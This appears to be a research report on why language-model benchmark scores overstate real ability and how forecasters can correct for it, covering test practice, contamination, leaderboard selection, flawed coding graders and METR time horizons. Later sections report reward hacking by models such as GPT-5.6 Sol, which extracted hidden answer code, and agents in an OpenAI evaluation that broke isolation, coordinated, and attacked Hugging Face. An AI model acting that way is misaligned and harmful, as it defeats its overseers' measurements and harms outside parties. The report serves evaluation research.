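Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practising for a test to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers didn't ban such training. Developers have good reasons to train models on questions and answers, since people will ask the models questions. They also usually adapt a base model before releasing it, so the base model's test score may be a poor measure of the product.

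Whether the lead counts as part of the proxy-target gap depends on the target. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so a lead that comes from handling multiple-choice options is nearly all gap. GSM8K is less clear, because a model that has trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems and can now solve more of them has got better at school mathematics. A forecaster would still be wrong to take the lead as a sign of better general reasoning, or of training methods that get more out of each unit of computing power. Across the two tests, giving models equal practice shrank the apparent improvement in the best scores for a given amount of computing power to about a sixth.

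Training models specifically for a test can make even a forecast of the test score inaccurate. Suppose growth in computing power adds 6 points a year, and over two years developers also introduce test-specific training worth 7 points. The score rises by 19 points, or 9.5 a year. Extending that line for two more years gives a forecast about 7 points too high, because further test-specific training would add little.

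New tests don't settle the matter, since developers can practise for those as well. The researchers ran the same models on five harder tests and gave them the same practice as before, without adapting it to the new questions. The lead is shown here as a share of the distance between the worst and best models:

| Test | Newer models' lead | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0% | No significant lead |
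| MMLU | 15.3% | No significant lead |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 14.5% | No significant lead |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU, ten options) | 13.7% | Cut by 19% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 12.1% | No significant lead |
| MATH level 5 (hardest problems in MATH) | 10.0% | Cut by 33% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 9.7% | Cut by 40%, no longer significant |

The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH could be real progress, or the models may have had the wrong kind of practice. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had hardly practised choosing the letters E to J, which MMLU-Pro also uses. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the lead after practice fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This suggests that the mismatch in format may explain part of that lead, but the change is small, and the lead on MATH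 remains unexplained.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Large language models sometimes show an ability that smaller ones lack altogether, which researchers call emergence. On MMLU, older models trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored no better than guessing, and scores rose quickly among those trained with more.

After practice on 64,000 questions, the same models began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth of what they had needed before. A straight line against the logarithm of computing power then explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%. Much of the apparent jump therefore arose because small models had relevant knowledge but couldn't yet handle the format.

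Other researchers had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a smoother measure, the Brier score, which gives credit according to the probability the model assigned to each option. The jump on MMLU remained, but scoring by likelihood, without listed options, gave a smoother curve.

This helps prediction, as it did with the hinted tests described earlier. But it also means that a jump doesn't always occur at the same model size. If developers start giving models practice earlier in training, the jump occurs in smaller models, and a forecaster may mistake that shift for a breakthrough.

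### The best scores at a given amount of computing power

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what a developer with a given budget can expect to achieve after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a finished one. The researchers used about 5,000 existing sets of results and tested roughly 2,400 more models themselves.

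For each test, Zhang and colleagues estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of computing power don't exceed. They preferred this to the record score because records depend on how many models people trained and on outliers. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH level 5. The next best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. They didn't investigate why the gap was so large.

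The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of the base model's computing power, σ runs from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The fitting procedure adds a penalty of about 0.98 for each point by which a model's score lies above the curve, and 0.02 for each point below it. These penalties balance when 2% of the models are above the curve and 98% are below.

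To see whether the boundary moved, Zhang and colleagues divided the models from a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ran to June 2024, and the others were the three quarters up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, this share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

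This check is less strict than it sounds. The intended share of new models that don't beat the boundary is 98%, so the actual share can be at most 2 points too high. If it is 2 points too low, 4% of new models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. Even a flat line that ignored computing power missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. A slow drift could also go unnoticed because each check covers only the next quarter.

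Two other results make the stability more convincing. The fitting penalty, which does depend on how far scores lie from the curve, also stayed stable on those four tests. The boundaries also remained upper limits for most of the newly tested models, which came out between April 2024 and March 2026. The main exceptions were on MATH level 5.

The boundary kept rising in mathematics. In a separate statistical model based on size and date, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter language model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rise is consistent with a stable boundary at a given level of computing power, because developers now train small models on far more text, which raises the computing power without adding parameters. A forecaster will therefore see rapid progress on MMLU-Pro when plotting scores against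 model size, but little when plotting them against computing power.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that scores at equal computing power had jumped, while Zhang and colleagues found that they barely moved on most tests. Much of the disagreement arises because Zhang and colleagues grouped all models up to June 2024 into one period. That period includes the November 2023 break, so they could only detect changes after June 2024.

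The two studies also compared different models. The earlier one averaged over base models, some with much more practice than others. The later one looked at models near the top of a large post-trained collection, and the best of those have probably had plenty of practice. Giving every model practice and looking only at the best may both be ways of comparing well-prepared models, which would explain why both give a fairly stable relation between score and computing power. In 2024, though, post-training alone had not made models equally prepared. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 36 chat and instruction-tuned models, the newer ones still scored higher until all of them had the same practice.

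A stable boundary doesn't rule out inflated scores, since it would be just as stable if practice added 7 points to every top score in every period.

The mathematics results are harder to reconcile. Equal practice removed the newer models' entire lead on GSM8K but only a third of their lead on MATH level 5, where the boundary kept rising. Some of that rise probably comes from better ways of training models to reason, and some may come from heavier practice on competition problems. The boundary can't be used to separate the two. Either way, a forecaster who assumed in 2024 that progress at equal computing power had come mostly from practice, and would now stop, would have badly underestimated mathematics scores.

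### Leaked questions and private tests

Contamination is hard to rule out. Developers often search their training text for exact copies of test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that these searches miss paraphrased questions and that contamination can also come from other datasets derived from a benchmark. Developers can also learn about a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly, without seeing any of the questions.

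Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination using AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. Models released before 6 February 2025 couldn't have trained on its questions, while later ones could. They compared each model's score with its score on MATH-500, an older set that predates all the models:

log-odds of AIME score = α + β · (log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γ · (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

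If later models had seen the AIME questions, they should have done better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, which would make γ positive. The estimate was positive, but with 90 models the evidence was weak (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of contamination but say a modest amount remains possible. The test also can't detect inflation that affects both sets equally, such as from training models heavily on competition mathematics in general.

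A better check would track the difference between successive models' scores on a public test and on a closely matched private one. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, so their results don't show whether that difference has widened. The AIME comparison comes closest to such a check, and it shows no clear widening.

Even comparing scores with those on a matching private test would not reveal the effect of practice, because both tests share a format. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public test and 78% on the private one, and its successor scores 90% and 88%. The gap stays at 2 points, yet practice could account for 7 of the 10 points gained on each test. The same problem affects GPQA. Its makers restrict access to the questions to prevent leaks, but newer models still outscored older ones until practice on other multiple-choice questions eliminated the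 difference.

### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena avoids most leaks because its visitors write new prompts every day, but developers can still choose which model to enter. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models in between. A developer who could publish only the higher score would look considerably stronger. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

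The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena says the larger numbers depended on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

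Singh and colleagues' identical models suggest a figure in between. Their scores had error ranges of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 or 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure implies noise about half as large, as expected with about four times as many votes. Both calculations estimate the effect of luck alone, and LMArena is right that fresh votes remove it. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

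New votes won't remove a real difference between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the operator's reply, argues that this is not a problem because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. That's fair if the goal is to measure what Arena visitors prefer, but the argument is weaker if the goal is to measure usefulness at work. The winning variant may have come first partly because visitors like its style, and more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

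Private testing also gives developers prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also studied the effect of training on Arena data, but measured it with Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts for which a language model grades the responses. LMArena objects that this doesn't show the same training would raise a score on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues justify using Arena-Hard by its 98.6% correlation with the Arena. But that correlation could weaken once developers train on Arena prompts, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

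Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought LMArena's first response missed the most interesting point, that developers could withdraw variants without anyone seeing their scores. In its longer reply, LMArena defends its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. Outsiders therefore still can't tell how many attempts are behind a published score, or whether that number is growing.

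The problem extends beyond the Arena. Amin (2026) notes in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that most benchmark scores for leading models come from the developers themselves, and that independent checks lag by weeks or months. A forecaster who uses the newest scores is therefore relying on those that outsiders have had the least time to check.

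## Coding and agent evaluations checked against other measures

Outsiders can check coding scores more easily than most other scores, because an experienced programmer can read the model's program after the test. When a model uses tools such as a command line for a long task, there is also a log of what it did. Several groups have used these programs and logs to compare automated scores with a second judgement.

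### Patches that maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem, usually a bug, sees the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The scorer then runs tests the model hasn't seen, and the patch succeeds if it passes all of them. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

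In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the problems. Most of these patches had passed the tests, and METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing which patches came from people. Years earlier, their projects had accepted all of these human patches, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

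On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). It also grew more slowly, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. METR treats the evidence for the gap as strong and the evidence for slower growth as weak.

METR also reports the unadjusted differences, which are 34.9 points in level and 15.5 points a year in growth. Because the adjustment changes only the maintainers' figures, the adjusted and unadjusted differences together imply that the automated score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted maintainer acceptance by about 18. On these estimates, about two-thirds of the measured improvement also counted as improvement by the maintainers' standard.

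That fraction depends heavily on which models are in the sample. When METR kept only models that were state of the art on release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference in growth fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). GPT-5 came late in the series and wrote noticeably lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, so including it lowered the end of the maintainers' trend line. The difference also varied by project. Acceptance grew 21.4 points a year more slowly than the automated score on Sphinx (standard error 7.6), but 12.1 points a year faster on scikit-learn (standard error 10.0). Sphinx had one reviewer and scikit-learn had two, so differences between reviewers may explain some of this variation.

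The 68% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 20 points if the true figure were 61% and about 27 if it were 75%, so there would be a gap in level either way.

Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to not solving the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. A forecaster who tracked acceptance alone would have missed that progress. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the success rate grew about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score.

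METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The maintainers also reviewed patches for old problems without their usual automated checks. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

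The 24-point gap therefore applies to a model's unattended first attempt. It doesn't measure how much time a programmer would save by working with the model and asking for corrections. METR's trial in early 2025 measured that more directly. It found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the best models at the time could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of the explanation may be that some patches pass the tests but need more work.

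### Tests that reject correct work

Automated graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch could reasonably lack, in one case a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the model wasn't asked to add.

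METR's figures seem to contradict this. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one problem (3.7%).

Much of the difference comes from how the two groups chose their samples. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, and flawed problems are concentrated there because greater ability doesn't help solve them. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found the same concentration. They checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated from this that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. METR's failed patches came from a wider range of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which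 failed about two-thirds of the 95 problems and presumably had real bugs in most of those patches.

Another difference is that OpenAI checked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether a maintainer would accept a particular patch. If 16% of problems are flawed and models always fail them, those problems make up about 37% of an average model's failures in METR's sample. But maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the patches that passed the tests. So even if every patch for a flawed problem worked, maintainers would have accepted perhaps 15% of the failed patches, or about four of 27. They accepted one, and chance could explain the difference.

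The 82 flawed problems would limit scores to about 84% if models always failed them. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so a forecaster could easily have mistaken this limit for a slowdown in ability. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes that mentioned a requirement missing from the problem description. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose in those six months. OpenAI also got every leading model it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks.

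OpenAI concludes that higher scores on this benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. That is plausible for the last few points, but the maintainers' study covers an earlier period, when the score was further from its ceiling and acceptance was also rising.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its reviewers flagged between 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 public tasks as broken, depending on whether AI agents or engineers did most of the reviewing. Some of these tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements, while others had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose low test coverage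 as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

These figures make the top score look suspicious. A model that passed every sound task and every task with thin tests, but none of the other broken tasks, would score about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The record was 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed some of the other broken tasks by guessing or remembering a requirement that the description left out or contradicted. Neither is much use for working on new software. OpenAI did find contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, though less often than on its predecessor.

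Other benchmarks have similar faults. Researchers at Berkeley showed that an agent could score highly on eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

### How METR fits the time horizon

METR's time horizons depend on a curve as well as on a scorer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

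chance of success = σ(β · log₂(h/t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, σ is again an S-shaped curve, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and that chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The curve is usually quite shallow. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.57. By that curve, the model would succeed on about 24% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. A shallow curve makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If the model had succeeded on 60% of tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes instead of 50%, with the same slope, its 50% horizon would have been about 4 hours 25 minutes.

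METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model solves some tasks and fails other, longer ones. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR now labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

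Choices in the analysis affect horizon estimates more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough for the newest models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which made the trend slightly less steep. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals about 1.3 months of progress.

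Some errors hardly affect the trend. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's time horizon rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, so the faults had lowered both estimates without changing the growth from one model to the other. METR also thinks its estimates of how long people take on the tasks are probably too long for professionals who already know the project, but overestimating all the times by the same factor wouldn't change the trend's slope.

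### Three horizons for one model

The two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol given at the start of this report, 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, come from the same runs. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

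METR tried a third rule too, which was to discard the cheating runs. Converting the differences into months at a doubling time of four months gives:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Months of trend above the standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 10.6 |
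| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | over 18 |

The difference between 11.3 and 71 hours is 2.65 doublings, and between 11.3 and 270 hours it is 4.58. At the seven-month doubling time of METR's longer historical series, these differences would correspond to about 19 and 32 months of progress. Even with the scoring rule held fixed, the interval for the standard estimate spans three doublings, or a year of progress at the faster rate.

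METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard rule may understate ability because it assumes that a model that cheated would otherwise have failed, and a cheating run gives little evidence of that. In Thaman's experiments, closing the main loopholes hardly reduced success rates, so the models could evidently have solved many of those tasks honestly. Honest success is less certain on METR's longest tasks, which are much harder.

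Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If it could have honestly solved 10 of the 40 it cheated on, its true rate is 40%. Discarding those runs then overstates its ability, because it cheated mostly where it would have failed. If the model's success curve has the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, and counting cheating as success rather than failure raises the log-odds of success by the same amount at every task length, the rise from 30% to 70% multiplies its time horizon by almost eight.

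Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. This is why the upper end of that interval is more than a year of continuous work.

The wording of tasks and prompts can also change how often a model cheats. Two evaluators applying the standard rule could therefore get different horizons for the same model, even if its ability to solve the tasks were the same in both evaluations.

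To judge the model's ability, METR turned to other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and to the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not allow AI research to be fully automated. This is a reasonable way to assess risk, but it limits what a forecaster can do with the result. If METR partly relied on the trend to decide how capable the model was, the model's apparent agreement with the trend doesn't count as fresh evidence that the trend continued. The other benchmarks have their own gaps, and OpenAI chose which scores to share. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was for confidential information and did not change its conclusions.)

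OpenAI also tested the model on real coding tasks from its own employees, looking for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports a rate of about one task in 400. Heavy cheating on METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves at work, although OpenAI also set a higher bar for what counted as misbehaviour, since a user might never notice a shortcut that produced a plausible answer.

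### Whether the spread has grown

In June 2025, METR wrote that it had seen increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks over the previous few months. That November, it estimated the effect on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon. A monitor flagged 27 of the model's 385 runs on the longer tasks, and reviewers confirmed that 14 were reward hacks. Counting those 14 runs (fewer than 4% of the 385) as failures lowered the horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, but METR thought the difference was too small to affect its conclusions.

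For GPT-5.4, in April 2026, the available figures are second-hand. A news report by Smith, labelled as AI-generated, gives METR's preliminary estimates as about 5.7 hours with hacks counted as failures and 13 with hacks counted as successes. Together with GPT-5.6 Sol, that makes three models:

| Model | Date | Hacks as failures | Hacks as successes | Ratio | Months of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
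| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 24 | over 18 |

The spread grew at each step, and the rule for counting hacks now affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its level. From November to June, the horizon's doubling time was about 3.4 months if hacks count as failures and little more than a month if they count as successes.

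These three points don't establish a trend in cheating. All three models come from OpenAI, and evaluators have most reason to publish both figures when they differ a lot. The ratio would also have grown somewhat even if the models had cheated equally often. As a model solves more of the suite, its horizon depends on a handful of long tasks, and changing the scores on those tasks moves the curve a long way. METR didn't publish the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs that cheated, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from more cheating and how much from the shortage of long tasks.

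The spread between the rules shows how much the horizon depends on one scoring decision, and it is different from the proxy-target gap. Under the standard rule, the horizon may understate what the model could do on these tasks and still overstate what it can do at work.

### From self-contained tasks to ordinary work

METR has long warned about the second problem. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a newcomer can do them without knowing the project's history. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests. In November 2025, METR wrote that agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

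For that reason, METR treated its benchmark projections as rough upper limits on real-world ability when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that OpenAI's models could have a horizon of up to about 13 hours by April 2026, and argued that even this would leave them well short of automating AI research, partly because performance on useful work lags behind benchmark scores. This is one of the few cases where someone extrapolated a score and deliberately discounted it before drawing a conclusion, although METR did not quantify the discount.

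Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. He points out that few of METR's tasks penalise mistakes or involve scarce resources, that none require working with other agents, and that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group. These are good reasons not to read a ten-hour horizon as ten hours of a professional's work. They are weaker reasons to doubt the growth trend, because the tasks were just as unrealistic for earlier models. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different absolute horizons, which supports this distinction.

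But growth could still differ if developers mostly improve models at work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and programs can easily score coding and mathematics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary, Naam argues that this is already visible in data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He says that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

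If Naam is right, the already large gap is growing. But four months is a short period, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. Employees also choose which tasks to give a model. If they assign harder tasks as models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while ability rises, much as exploit rates can rise when evaluators move to harder tests.

METR has since tried to test more of this kind of work. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks, including some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities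 were still improving exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results show a difference in level on the judgement tasks. To learn whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or started later, a forecaster would need results from the same tasks on several generations of models. A score of zero useful evaluations is a poor starting point for a trend, as small models' zeros on hard tests were, because a model that is nearly good enough and one that is nowhere close can both score zero.

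### When agents investigate the scorer

The flawed scorers described so far produced misleading numbers, but in July 2026 one led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

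Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 logs of the agents' reasoning and actions. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. With no honest way to pass, these agents looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack resulted from this search, and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

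The conclusion about motive is less certain than the counts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Still, they had access to the reasoning of the agents they were investigating, which outside evaluators seldom get.

The impossible tasks in ExploitGym resemble the broken ones in OpenAI's coding audits. In the audits, a faulty task made a model lose a point or rewarded it for remembering an answer. In ExploitGym, faulty tasks gave hundreds of capable agents the same reason to attack the scoring system. A capability curve drawn from ExploitGym would show how many agents passed, but not that 700 of them had attacked a company that had no part in the test.

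## Ways to model or bound the effect in a forecast

A forecaster who suspects that a score is inflated can do more than add a caveat. There are at least six procedures to choose from, and they need quite different data:

| Procedure | What the forecaster needs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the gap as its own trend | A second, costlier measure for several generations of models | None on forecasts; a proposal |
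| Report bounds under rival scoring rules | Results for every run, with suspect runs marked | None on forecasts; a proposal |
| Equalise pressure before comparing | Models that one can train further, and practice data | On comparisons between models |
| Fit a curve that can turn down | The target measured at several levels of pressure | On new laboratory data |
| Check coverage on later models | Hundreds of dated scores | On later models' scores |
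| Allow for a break in the trend | A view about how often trends break | None on forecasts; a proposal |

The tests in the last column all used benchmark scores or laboratory rewards. None of them checked a forecast of useful work.

### A trend for the gap

The most direct method is to score several generations of models on both a benchmark that developers optimise for and a comparable test that they don't, then fit a line to the gap between the two scores against release date. The forecaster then extrapolates the benchmark score and the gap separately, and subtracts the projected gap from the projected score.

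METR's comparison of automated coding scores with maintainers' decisions is the right kind of evidence for modelling this effect. The gap between the two grew by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, which gives a 95% range of about −1.2 to 20.4. At that rate, the gap would grow by 19 points over two years, with a range of −2 to 41.

A forecast also needs the starting level. The gap averaged 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) across models whose average release date was around April 2025. If the errors in level and growth are independent, the gap in April 2027 is:

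24.2 + 2 × 9.6 ± 1.96 × √(2.7² + (2 × 5.5)²) = 43 ± 22 points

Someone who expects an automated score of 85% by then would forecast that maintainers accept 42%, with a range of 19% to 64%. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the growth rate.

Even so, the range is too narrow. METR's standard errors apply only to the five models it tested, so they leave out how the estimate would change with other models. If we use only the models that were state of the art on release, the estimated growth in the gap is 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which gives a range of about −20 to 28. These data don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

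The result also depends on how the forecaster defines the target. Without METR's adjustment for how often maintainers accepted human patches, the gap grew by 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6, 95% interval 6.5 to 24.5), which is clearly above zero. The unadjusted figure suits forecasts of how many patches maintainers will accept, while the adjusted one suits forecasts of how models compare with people.

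Reviewing more patches would make the estimated slope more precise, but including models released over a longer period would help more. If the models are spaced in the same pattern, the slope's standard error is inversely proportional to the time covered, but only to the square root of the number of patches reviewed. METR's models came out over about 15 months. Covering 30 months with the same number of patches would halve the standard error, while halving it within the original 15 months would take four times as many patches.

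The method fails when the score nears its ceiling. A gap that grows by 9.6 points a year can't keep growing once the automated score has stopped rising, unless maintainers start accepting fewer patches. Fitting the gap in log-odds avoids most of this problem. If a model scores 80% on the tests and maintainers accept 50% of its patches, the gap is 30 points, or 1.39 in log-odds. If the log-odds gap stayed fixed, a later model that scored 95% would have an acceptance rate of 83%, and the gap would shrink to 12 points.

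### Bounds under rival scoring rules

Often there is no second measure, only a disagreement about how to count some of the runs. The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification to work with such data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. It also explains the simplest bounds, which come from filling in every missing outcome with the lowest possible value and then with the highest.

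For a success rate, the two bounds are:

lowest = share of honest successes

highest = share of honest successes + share of disputed runs

In the earlier example, with 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 cheating runs, the bounds are 30% and 70%. Running more tasks won't narrow that range, because its width equals the share of cheating runs.

Sampling error widens the bounds further. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), a study of how conferences match reviewers to papers, faced the same problem with missing ratings. It set them first to the lowest value on the rating scale and then to the highest, and extended the resulting bounds with a confidence interval that Manski devised with Guido Imbens. When the bounds are far apart, this interval adds about 1.645 standard errors at each end instead of 1.96, because the true value can't be near both ends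 at once. For the 100 tasks above, the range becomes roughly 22 to 78%.

METR's strictest and most generous time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are extremes of the same kind. Discarding the cheating runs is different because it assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded on those runs as often as it did on its other runs at tasks of the same length.

The forecaster then extends each estimate separately. Here is when the horizon would reach 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, under each rule:

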